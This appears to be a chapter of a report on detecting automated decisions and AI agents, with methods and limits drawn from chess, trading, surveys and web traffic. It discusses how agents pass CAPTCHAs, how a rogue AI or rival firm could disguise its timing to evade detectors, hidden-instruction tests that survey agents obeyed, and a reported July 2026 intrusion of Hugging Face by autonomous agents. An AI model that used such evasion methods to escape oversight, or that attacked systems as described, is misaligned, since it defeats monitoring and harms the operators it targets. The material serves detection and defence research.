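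Counting how often a player chooses the engine's favorite move is not enough, because strong players find good moves unaided and some positions have only one sensible move. The method used by FIDE, the international chess federation, comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. As Turk and Polson (2026) describe in *Chess Signatures of Play*, Regan's model estimates the probability $r_i$ that a player of a given strength would choose the engine's first choice in position $i$. It then compares the number of matches $M$ with the number expected:

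$$z = \frac{M - \sum r_i}{\sqrt{\sum r_i(1-r_i)}}$$

Suppose a player matches the engine in 65 of 100 positions. If players with the same rating match half the time, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so $z$ is 3. If a weaker player with a 40 percent chance of matching in each position also gets 65 matches, $z$ is 5.1. Officials usually treat values above about 4 as suspicious, so the same match count would be suspicious only for the weaker player.

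Move times add to the evidence from the moves themselves. People usually think longer about close choices, including difficult positions in a game. According to *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), a suspicious player may take about five seconds over every move, whether obvious or extremely hard to find. An engine user can defeat this check by waiting before some moves. Move times also don't make a single game conclusive. The model in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) estimates a player's rating from both moves and times. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated both at about 1460.

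Occasional engine use is much harder to detect than constant use. If a player would match the engine half the time anyway, consulting it on three moves of a 40-move game adds only 1.5 matches on average, while the total typically varies by about three through chance alone. At that rate, the average $z$ would reach 4 only after some 70 games. Yet *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that sparse, well-timed help has a disproportionate effect on results.

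Turk and Polson ran simulations with a different test, which measures whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions. Over a 40-game match, the test almost never detected players who used an engine for five or fewer of their 40 moves per game. It detected 15 percent of those who used one for eight moves, 79 percent at twelve and all of them at twenty.

They also constructed a cheater whom Regan's total could not detect. This player finds the best moves in the hardest positions and plays slightly worse in easy ones, which leaves the number of matches unchanged. Their own test caught 61 percent of these cheaters over 40 games. They built the simulated cheating around the pattern their test measures, so the results for real players could be worse. Similarly, if a firm automates only its hardest decisions, an average over all its decisions could still look entirely human.

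Improbable results can also mislead. In 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's run of 45.5 points from 46 online games was too unlikely to be honest. Chess.com examined Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A streak that is unlikely in any particular 46 games is much less surprising when a player has played thousands. A later analysis put the probability that Nakamura had played honestly at about 99.6 percent.

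Chess officials have two advantages that an observer of a firm or an army would lack. A rating gives them an independent measure of what the player can do unaided, and anyone can run the engines that a cheater is likely to use. Without a copy of the rival's software, an observer cannot count how often the rival's decisions match the software's choices. The observer could instead model how people choose and look for decisions that depart from the model. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes Maia, a chess program that predicts the moves of human players at different levels of skill. For a rival, the best available substitute for such a model would be the rival's own decisions from before it automated.

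### Round numbers

An observer can detect some human habits without a model of good decisions. People tend to choose round numbers, such as 500 shares over 487 or an offer of $20 over $19.83. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) cites studies that found unusually many trades at multiples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 shares on the New York exchanges and at multiples of 500 in London. A program that calculates each quantity does not produce round numbers unusually often unless someone designs it to.

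*Crypto Wash Trading* used people's tendency to trade in round numbers to look for fake volume on 29 cryptocurrency exchanges. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves, usually with a program, to make a market look busy. On regulated exchanges, trade sizes clustered at round numbers, as they do in stock markets. Many unregulated exchanges showed much less clustering, as would be expected if programs made a large number of the trades. The study estimated that fake trades averaged more than 70 percent of reported volume on unregulated exchanges.

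The share formula also works here with round numbers, which are a sign of people rather than machines. Suppose people choose a multiple of 100 for 30 percent of their trades, and a program does so for 1 percent. If 12 percent of a rival's trades are round, people made (12 − 1)/(30 − 1), or about 38 percent, of all its trades, and machines made the other 62 percent.

Both rates depend on local custom. The algorithm that repriced ADC Telecommunications shares sent every order for 100 shares because that is a standard size on US exchanges, so an observer relying on roundness would have taken it for a person. The observer could just as easily mistake a person's decision for a machine's. If a manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and a program splits the purchase into irregular pieces, none of the trades will be round.

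## Telling people from AI agents online

An observer who runs a website that the rival uses, such as an online shop where the rival's buyers order supplies, can record pointer movements, typing and scrolling as well as choices and timestamps. These records may show whether a person or an AI agent was operating the browser but, as with text and code, they don't show who made the decision.

### Social-media bots

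Years before AI agents could browse the web, researchers were trying to tell people from software on social media. One of the most popular tools was Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts by how much they resembled bots. *Social Bots* (2023) describes it as a supervised machine-learning tool, meaning its developers trained it on accounts already labeled as human or automated.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that the bot-detection tool Botometer misclassified many real people's accounts as bots: 12 percent for Nobel laureates, 17.7 percent for Reuters journalists and 35.9 percent for staff of the German news agency dpa. The tool also misclassified 60.7 percent of the bots in one public collection as human.

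Botometer flagged 39.3 percent of the bots in that collection and 35.9 percent of dpa's staff, so a flag on a dpa employee has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the account is a bot. For a Nobel laureate, the ratio is about 3.3. Before accusing anyone, an observer needs a false-alarm rate measured on people who use the service much as the accused person does.

False-alarm rates can also change abruptly. Botometer once misclassified 47 percent of members of the US Congress as bots, but only 0.4 percent in May 2019. If its developers had added those accounts to the training data, the improvement would not extend to other accounts.

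Many researchers chose a cutoff for Botometer scores and called every account above it a bot, although Botometer's documentation advised against this. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) recounts Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's criticism of this practice. They added that even a carefully chosen cutoff can misclassify many people as bots and many bots as people.

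### What a website records

A website starts collecting evidence before the visitor does anything on the page. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the visitor's software opens a secure connection with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of that list often identify the software. Each page request then carries headers that name the browser and the preferred language, and a script on the page can read details like screen size and installed fonts.

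The script can also log every pointer movement, click, keystroke and scroll. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran such a script on a website they built, which had a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven AI agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students supplied another 546 records. Every visitor had a separate web address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record.

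They turned each visit into 418 numbers describing the browser and 50 describing behavior, such as how long each key was held down and the time between keys. They gave 80 percent of the visits, labeled with the visitor's identity, to a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pointer moved before a click. The program picks the questions that best separate the labeled visitors, then adds trees to correct the errors of earlier ones. They tested the result on the remaining 20 percent of visits.

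Browser features were of limited use because several agents ran in the same kind of browser. Behavior was much more useful. Some agents pasted whole answers where a person would type, some repeatedly deleted and retyped their text, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page.

In a separate trial, the classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot protection blocked only one. The comparison favors the classifier, which had trained on the same agents on the same website. A commercial service also has to avoid blocking real customers, so it may let doubtful visitors through.

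### The pause-think-act pattern

An agent built on a language model might have a recognizable rhythm, pausing while the model reads the page and then carrying out several actions in a burst. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) designed four timing features to capture this pattern. One measured whether the gaps between actions fell into two groups, short and long.

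One study recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and its conventional bots were simulated.

Choudhary and colleagues then removed features from the classifier one at a time, dropping the least important each time. All four timing features were gone by the tenth removal, and the classifier still caught every agent. Two features were enough for this: how often the pointer reported a movement and how much click length varied. A person using a mouse makes many small movements, and their clicks vary in length. Playwright moves the pointer in jumps and completes each click in under two milliseconds.

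The agents remained detectable even when they replayed pointer paths recorded from people, because Playwright still produced the clicks and scrolling. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that they were detecting the automation tool rather than the model's reasoning. An agent that controls the computer in another way would probably escape detection, but they did not test other tools. An ordinary script that uses Playwright but contains no AI would leave similar traces, so the classifier could mistake it for an agent. The simulated bots cannot show how often this would happen.

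Another doubt concerns the human data, because solving a visual CAPTCHA requires steady use of the mouse, while a person reading an article may hardly touch it. To check whether differences between the tasks explained their result, Choudhary and colleagues removed features tied to typing and scrolling, and agent detection remained perfect. But they kept the rate of pointer movement, which also depends on the task, so people who are mostly reading could produce more false alarms than the study found.

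Older detectors, built to separate people from conventional bots, can mistake AI agents for people. Choudhary and colleagues trained several classifiers only on people and conventional bots, then tested them on AI agents. One neural network labeled 39.1 percent of the agent sessions human, while one set of decision trees labeled none of them human. The misses disappeared when the researchers added agents as a third category. A classifier using a single feature also caught every agent, but only because it had learned to label every visitor an agent, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

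### The model and the software around it

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six web agents with 30 people and three crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits to a test site. Tasks on the site included submitting an address and finding a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel.

Kang and colleagues report that a classifier using only the timing of page requests identified the visitor correctly 85.7 percent of the time. It did worst with people, for whom its F1 score was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for ChatGPT's agent and 0.90 for Claude's. An F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group.

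Kang and colleagues attribute the timing differences mainly to the design of the agent system. This is supported by three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), which the classifier could usually tell apart by timing (scores from 0.72 to 0.79) even though they all used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. Their differences must have come from the software around the model or the machines it ran on. The other three agents each combined a different model with different software, so either could explain their timing.

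A classifier using features based on pointer and keyboard behavior correctly identified every agent and person. The test site made this easier, since four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the features included which pages a visitor had opened. The human sample was also small. A classifier that mislabels 9.5 percent of people would still make no mistakes in a sample of 30 about one time in twenty.

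To protect their privacy, participants used a researcher's laptop, so a classifier that seemed to recognize people from the network features of their connections may partly have recognized that laptop.

### Agents the classifier has not seen

As with detectors of machine-written code, a classifier is useful against a rival only if it works on agents that were not in its training data. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Known By Their Actions*, using 14 models performing tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. They knew every session was automated and tried to identify the model behind it.

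All 14 models first worked through the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out the actions it chooses. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across four sets of tasks, while guessing would give about 0.07. The highest score for a single model was 0.96. Timing was the most useful evidence here, although Choudhary and colleagues did not need it. The two findings are compatible because people and automation tools produce different pointer events, while models sharing a harness produce the same kinds of event, so their pace is one of the few things that distinguish them.

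When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its scores with six models fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, around the 0.17 expected from guessing. Training on both harnesses brought them back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. Scores also fell when the website changed. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon sessions scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

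The researchers also left one model out of the training data at a time and checked whether the classifier could recognize its sessions as unfamiliar. They measured how often it rated a random session from the missing model as less familiar than a random session from a known one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most models scored above 60 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 84 percent. Seed-2-lite scored as low as 38 percent, even though it was the easiest model to identify when the classifier was trained on it.

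An observer therefore could not expect a classifier trained on public agents to identify a rival's private model running through private software, though the observer might still recognize a common automation tool. Data from one website would not help much either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that reliable passive detection generally depends on large and diverse datasets, which favors companies that see traffic across much of the web. Even those companies have to keep collecting data, since agents change with each release. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse over time and did not test it on later versions of the agents.

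### Agents that answer surveys

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger human sample. It compares survey responses from 3,242 people with those from nine combinations of model and software, each of which completed the same survey 40 times. Respondents listed words they associated with AI, rated their trust in it and wrote a short explanation.

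Checking total completion time would have identified few of the agents. The researchers paid people £0.75 at a rate of £9 an hour, which implies they expected the survey to take about five minutes. Three of the nine agents typically finished in less than three minutes, but the other six took between five and ten and a half minutes.

Timing individual answers revealed more than timing the whole survey. The agent Manus's median time for the whole survey was seven and a half minutes, which could pass for a person's. But in each of the first four boxes for word associations, its median time from selecting the box to the final input was a tenth of a second or less. Nobody can type a word that fast, and the survey blocked pasting.

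Rilla and colleagues conclude that written answers distinguished agents from people best. They used a language model to turn each answer into 1,024 numbers. For each number they took the gap between the average agent and the average person, measured in standard deviations, and combined the gaps into a single distance:

$$D = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2}$$

Here $g_1$ is the gap on the first number, $g_2$ is the gap on the second, and so on, and $d$ is how many numbers describe the answer. The median text distance was about 21 for agents built entirely from open models and software, and about 16 for fully commercial ones. Distances for timing and ratings were far smaller.

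That comparison is biased against timing because $D$ grows with $d$. If the averages differ by half a standard deviation on every number, $D$ is 0.5 for completion time, which is a single number, and 16 for text. The average for 40 people chosen at random would typically be about 5 away from the average for everyone else on text. Distances of 16 and 21 are too large to be due to chance, so the agents did write differently from people. But $D$ cannot show that text is better evidence than timing, and because it compares group averages, it gives no error rate for judging a single respondent.

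### Active tests

All the methods above rely on what the visitor happens to reveal. An active test presents a stimulus that people and machines respond to differently. Rilla and colleagues built several into their survey, including a checkbox that people could not see but software reading the page's code could tick. They also hid six written instructions. Five caught almost nothing, but the sixth, an instruction to mention mango ice cream in the final comments, was much more effective.

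The table shows each agent's failure rate on four of the checks and its median time. reCAPTCHA is Google's bot detector, and the version in the survey scores visitors in the background instead of setting a puzzle. The first five agents used Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension, and the last four are commercial products.

| Agent | Median time (seconds) | Failed reCAPTCHA | Ticked the hidden box | Followed the mango instruction | Tried to paste |
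|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 627 | 8% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 | 305 | 30% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 555 | 10% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 145 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 163 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Browser Use | 69 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity Comet | 416 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT Agent | 486 | 60% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 453 | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

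No single check caught every agent, but every agent failed at least one of reCAPTCHA, the mango instruction and the paste check in all 40 of its runs. Such a combination is easy to find after seeing the results, though, and a tenth agent might pass all three. The table of failure rates also covers only agents. People try to paste too, so an observer would need to know how often people fail these checks before treating a failure as evidence.

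A response to hidden text is the strongest of these signs. People cannot see the instruction, so a respondent who mentions mango ice cream for no apparent reason has almost certainly let software read the page. A rare exception might be someone whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud. A lack of response shows very little. The agents that followed the mango instruction worked from the page's code without screenshots, while the four that ignored it also had screenshots. This kind of test may therefore lose its value as more agents use screenshots. The hidden checkbox might remain useful a little longer, since it still detected Browser Use every time and Manus more than half the time.

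Another item showed a duck drawn in the style of the well-known duck-rabbit illusion. Models that have seen many copies of the illusion tend to report it even when the picture contains only a duck. Qwen 3 Coder made this mistake in 43 percent of its runs and GPT-4o in none. But neither received screenshots of the survey, so a correct answer may have been a guess. A wrong answer is also only weak evidence that the respondent is a machine, because a hurried person who recognizes the style could make the same mistake.

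Over the past two decades, machines have learned to solve one kind of CAPTCHA after another, and designers have responded by moving from distorted text to pictures, puzzles and small games. From January to May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six AI agents to websites protected by CAPTCHAs and other common defenses, and some of the agents got past all of them. Even when a person solves the CAPTCHA, the rest of the visit may be automated, because bot operators can pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs.

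Some websites instead require the visitor's computer to complete a calculation before the page loads. Visiting millions of pages then takes more computing, but an agent's browser can do the calculation as well as a person's, so completing it isn't evidence that the visitor is a person.

Results also depend on which agents researchers include. Cloudflare's check let all nine survey agents through, but Rilla and colleagues had already dropped Skyvern because it could not get past Cloudflare. The agents' zero failure rate therefore applies only to those that could reach the survey.

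Decoy servers offer something that no legitimate visitor has a reason to use. Fayolle and colleagues put theirs at randomized web addresses to keep people from arriving by accident. A visit shows that someone or something is exploring where it has no reason to be, but the visitor could be an ordinary crawler rather than an AI agent. To confirm that an agent had used the live page, the researchers required it to submit a form containing a code generated for that visit. A decoy can stay useful as long as visitors don't recognize it, while the features that identify the kind of visitor become outdated much sooner.

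Some of the six agents got past every defense, but Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all six from people and from one another by their network, header and browser features. A website can therefore have good evidence that an agent visited even if it failed to block it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company said the agents took thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, and that their control infrastructure moved itself between public services. The attacking software appeared to be built on a framework for security research, but Hugging Face could not identify the model it used.

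OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The intrusion is a rare case in which a victim publicly inferred automation from behavior and the operator later confirmed it. One correct inference does not show how often such inferences are wrong, because companies that wrongly blame AI agents may never learn of their mistake.

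Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Spread over a 48-hour weekend, that is about one every ten seconds. An ordinary script could easily produce events at that rate, so the number was evidence of automation but not of AI agents. To tell an agent from a script, an investigator would have to examine what the intruder did after finding something unexpected, or recognize the software it used. The company did not explain in its statement how it ruled out a person directing the agents from time to time.

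More events would probably not have been enough to identify the model. In the experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the classifier reached 95 percent of its full performance after 100 events. Hugging Face had 170 times as many events, though attack commands are not directly comparable to clicks on a web page. It apparently lacked labeled examples of the same model working through the same software.

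An observer of a distant rival would usually see far fewer events than Hugging Face did and would know less about each one. Hugging Face could read the intruder's commands and trace which passwords and keys it had taken, because the attack took place on the company's own machines. An observer outside a rival's systems might see only a price change or an order, not the steps that led to it.

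## How automation can be hidden, and what hiding costs

A rival that has promised to keep people involved in decisions can automate them anyway and make the results look like people's work. It can delay its responses, vary their timing, automate only a few decisions, or have a person approve decisions without examining them. Each method gives up some benefits of automation and keeps others, so whether a rival hides its automation will depend largely on how much it would lose by doing so.

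### Added delay

If a firm's software could respond to a competitor in 50 milliseconds but the firm makes it wait five minutes, no test based on human reaction or reading time will flag the response. But the firm will miss every opportunity that lasts less than five minutes. A high-frequency trader would lose nearly all of its opportunities this way, while a shop that reprices its shelves once a day would lose almost none.

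The delay leaves the firm's other savings intact. A person who spends five minutes on each decision makes 12 an hour. Software can hold any number of cases at once, so if 1,200 arrive in an hour, it can answer each one five minutes after it arrives. The firm would need 100 people working without a break to do the same.

An observer who counts decisions can reduce this advantage. If the observer knows that the firm has ten reviewers, 1,200 decisions an hour would exceed the firm's workload ceiling. To hide its automation, the firm has to make no more than about 120 decisions an hour and keep all ten reviewers on its payroll, because dismissing them would lower the ceiling. Its labor savings then depend on what other work it can find for the reviewers.

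Outside monitoring can therefore enforce slowness much better than it can enforce human judgment, because a cheater who wants to avoid detection has to act at a human pace whether or not a human is making the decisions.

In some agreements, the parties mainly want to slow their systems down. Suppose two rivals fear that their systems will react to each other and escalate before anyone notices. If each reaction takes 50 milliseconds, the systems can make 72,000 moves in an hour. If each takes five minutes, they can make only 12, which gives people on both sides time to see what is happening, call each other and switch the systems off. The delay protects them even if machines make every decision. It also makes cheating less rewarding, because a machine that must wait five minutes is no faster than a person who takes five minutes to decide.

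Other agreements exist because the parties want a person to weigh each case, for example before a strike that might kill civilians. A delay does not serve that purpose if the machine makes the same decision five minutes later.

### Varied timing

A wait of exactly five minutes every time would look mechanical, so a careful rival would also vary its delays. This has almost no disadvantage if the average delay stays the same. Keeping human hours can be a bigger disadvantage. A 40-hour week covers 24 percent of the hours in a week, so a system that acts only during office hours gives up about three-quarters of the time it could have used, unless the firm's market is open only during those hours.

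Bollinger and colleagues asked three specialists in cybersecurity and AI safety about timing, and all three doubted that it could serve as the main sign of an autonomous AI. One described a long contest over jitter, the small irregularities in the timing of actions. Defenders noticed that automated attacks lacked it, so attackers began to randomize their timing, and defenders then tried to recognize the randomizing algorithms. Another expected a rogue AI to work by day and pause at night. The third thought an AI might not need a disguise, since an agent with no deadline could divide a large task into ordinary steps whose timing would look human. Because of these doubts, the study gave non-human pacing a low rating.

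The three specialists trust output patterns more, meaning what a system produces and whether it suits the task. One is over-thoroughness. To disguise a program, a human attacker might scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an AI might scramble the entire codebase. Another is a mismatch between skill and goal, such as an attack of state-level sophistication on a trivial target. In pricing, a comparable sign might be a shop that changes 40,000 prices by a cent or two after one supplier's costs rise slightly.

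A firm may also lose more by hiding its output patterns than by hiding its speed. It can slow its software down without making the decisions worse, but to hide thoroughness it has to leave useful work undone.

This ranking rests on only those three interviews, and when the study appeared in June 2026 there were no confirmed incidents to test it against. Other interviewees were less hopeful about detection in general. A security engineer, describing years of attempts to flag abnormal behavior automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile.

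The specialists were also thinking of an AI that hides because discovery would end its activity. A firm has to weigh the risk of discovery against lost profits, and may decide that the disguise isn't worth the lost speed. Timing could therefore reveal automation at some firms even if it would miss a capable rogue AI.

### Automating only a few decisions

A rival can hide its automation by leaving most decisions to people and automating only those where machines help most. Suppose an observer's test flags 80 percent of machine decisions and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If people made all of 10,000 decisions, the test would flag about 500, and chance would typically move that number by about 22 in either direction. If machines made 40 of the decisions, the test would flag about 30 more, which the observer could easily mistake for chance.

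With a million decisions, chance typically moves the number of flags by 218, and machines could make 400 of the decisions before the excess stood out as clearly as it would with 40 in 10,000. When the total grows a hundredfold, the number of automated decisions that can stay hidden grows only tenfold, so their share falls from 0.4 percent to 0.04 percent. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) proved a similar rule for network traffic in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*. An intruder can hide a number of extra packets proportional to the square root of the number observed, and will very probably be caught if it adds many more.

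The square-root rule assumes a watcher who knows exactly how normal traffic behaves, but an observer of a rival has only an estimate. If the observer assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and the true rate is 5.1 percent, a million human decisions will produce 1,000 more flags than expected. The 400 automated decisions would add less than a third as many. A rival can therefore hide more automated decisions than the rule suggests.

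With this method, the rival gives up nearly all of the labor savings from automation, since people still make more than 99 percent of the decisions. It makes sense only when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, as with occasional engine use in chess. A trading firm, for example, might earn much of its profit in the minutes after surprising news. An observer who can guess which decisions matter most should test them separately, so that thousands of routine decisions don't make the automated ones harder to detect.

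### Nominal approval

The simplest way to hide automation is to have a clerk approve each decision without reading it. The approvals then come at human speed, with human irregularity and breaks for lunch. Timing tests are used to find signs that no person took part, but they cannot measure how much the clerk thought about each decision. This method adds a few seconds per decision and costs the firm one salary.

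A volume of approvals above the workload ceiling can still expose the practice. If a proper review takes at least a minute, 1,000 approvals a day are too many for one clerk working seven hours. Three clerks could review up to 1,260, so 1,000 approvals would fall below the ceiling even if each clerk spent two seconds on a decision and the rest of the day on other work.

Nominal approval therefore costs more as volume grows. If the observer's estimate of the minimum review time is accurate, a firm that stays under the ceiling has to employ enough people to review properly, and it has less to gain by telling them to skip it. But if proper review takes ten minutes and the observer assumes one, the firm can pass the test with a tenth of the staff that proper review requires.

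Human approval at a rival may become a formality without anyone planning to deceive. Bollinger and colleagues attribute an outage at Amazon Web Services to developers who let AI agents push code without review. One interviewee expected more cases in which "AI just did things" and people allowed it because "they got lazy". A rival where this happens might sincerely report that people approve everything.

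There are other reasons to treat a rival's own account of its automation as weak evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for every moderation action, such as removing a post, and to record whether the action was automated. According to *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), 99 percent of recent statements from X (formerly Twitter) reported purely manual moderation, yet X also consistently reported zero delay in acting. Every other platform in the study that reported short delays also reported heavy automation. The zeros might reflect how X fills in its dates rather than how fast it acts, but then the dates in its statements would be unreliable.

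*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found another contradiction at Facebook and Instagram. Their transparency reports described fully automated detection and decisions, but none of the statements they filed in the database recorded a fully automated decision. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in Europe and concluded that early concerns about transparency had persisted a year after the database opened. The law requires platforms to file these statements, so an observer should be at least as cautious about a rival's voluntary assurances.

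### A limit on any detector

The better a disguise matches a machine's behavior to people's, the worse any detector must perform. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two patterns of behavior are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible behavior's probabilities under the two patterns.

Suppose people respond quickly to 20 percent of events, at medium speed to 50 percent and slowly to 30 percent. A disguised machine responds quickly to 30 percent, at medium speed to 50 percent and slowly to 20 percent. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.1.

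A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that the detector rates a random machine decision as more machine-like than a random human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, linked this score to total variation:

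$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The bound holds because the detection rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV. If $x$ is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate is at most $x + \text{TV}$, and it cannot exceed 1. The largest possible area under the curve is therefore

$$\int_0^{1-\text{TV}} (x+\text{TV})\,dx + \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

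At a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing. The best possible detector in the example above scores 0.575.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the limit as an error rate. If human and machine cases are equally common, even the best possible detector misclassifies at least $\frac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$ of them on average, where TV is the total variation distance between the human and machine distributions. At a TV of 0.1, that is 45 percent. Better software cannot reduce this minimum, because the observation does not contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

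But an observer can collect more observations. In the example, people would respond quickly to about 20 events in 100 and the machine to about 30, while chance would typically move either number by four or five. Over 1,000 events, people would respond quickly to about 200 and the machine to about 300, while chance would typically move either number by only 13 to 15, so the observer would almost never confuse the two. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. It calculates that the number of independent observations needed grows in proportion to $1/\text{TV}^2$, so a machine with a TV of 0.01 would take about 100 times as many observations to detect as one with a TV of 0.1.

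In one experiment, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent text would have raised its AUROC only to about 0.81, so something other than the extra evidence probably helped.

The reply is weaker when observations depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 decisions come from ten standing instructions, 100 from each. If all the decisions under one instruction have the same speed, the observer has only ten independent observations. Even if the correlation within each group is only 0.5, the 1,000 decisions are worth about 20 independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, such as sentences on the same topic, and find that detection then requires more texts.

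More data also cannot correct a mistaken idea of how people behave. If a rival's staff respond quickly to 30 percent of events because they are well trained, an observer who sees 1,000 decisions can be almost certain that they are faster than the people in the comparison group, and may then conclude with great confidence that they are machines. Schnell argues that neither human nor machine writing has a single pattern. Schoolchildren and mathematicians, for example, write differently. A general detector would have to separate every plausible human pattern from every plausible machine one.

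TV can also change. A rival that learns what the observer measures can make its software behave more like a human on those measures. The observer can then measure something else or introduce new stimuli. Schnell shows that the best strategy for choosing each question based on earlier answers is at least as informative as any fixed list of questions. Each unexpected stimulus adds a situation where the rival's software has to behave as a person would.

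### Compliant rivals that look automated

People can also look like machines without trying to. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89.

Liang and colleagues traced many of these errors to predictable wording. Several early detectors flagged text that a language model could easily predict, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6 percent.

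The problem can be avoided. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported nearly perfect results, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Calibrating a test on the kind of work the rival produces should likewise reduce false alarms.

Strict rules can make an organization's decisions as predictable as those essays. A loan officer who approves every application that meets six written conditions will decide as consistently as a program and probably take about the same time on each case. The bank may have adopted the rules to make its officers fair and accountable, but the officers look more automated the more closely they follow the rules.

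Planning ahead can distort the results of a workload test as well as a speed test. If a committee spends a week agreeing how to respond to an event that then occurs 5,000 times, the staff may seem to have had no time to review 5,000 decisions, when they may have carefully reviewed the one decision that mattered.

Decision aids increase the number of cases a person can responsibly decide. If software gathers the documents and highlights the unusual points, a case that used to take ten minutes might take 30 seconds, so each reviewer can handle 20 times as many. An observer who still assumes ten minutes per case will wrongly accuse a compliant firm. But a reviewer who spends only 30 seconds on a case may also have stopped checking the software's output, and the two situations can look identical from outside.

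Such errors can also affect machines where the rules require them. Moltbook, a site meant only for AI agents, briefly suspended the account eudaemon_0 for failing a test meant to confirm that an AI was running it, according to Lewis. The same account had posted two long comments less than a millisecond apart.

Schnell distinguishes several steps between finding that a text resembles machine writing and concluding that its author broke a rule, and each step needs its own evidence. Similarly, a rival's very fast response may show that software sent it, but the observer needs further evidence that nobody approved it beforehand, and must then show that the agreement forbade what the rival did.

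False accusations also give honest rivals a reason to disguise themselves. An honest firm that fears being mistaken for an automated one may slow its responses or vary their timing, just as a cheater would, so the observer cannot treat signs of disguise as proof of cheating.

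## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding what an alarm triggers

An observer who waits for stronger evidence before raising an alarm will accuse fewer honest rivals but miss more dishonest ones. The best threshold depends on how common violations are and on what the observer plans to do after an alarm.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an observer monitors 100 trading desks that have promised to leave every decision to people, and two of them are breaking the promise. The observer's test detects 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant desks. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and 4.9 of the 98 compliant desks. The chance that a flagged desk is in breach is therefore

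$$\frac{1.8}{1.8+4.9} \approx 27\%$$

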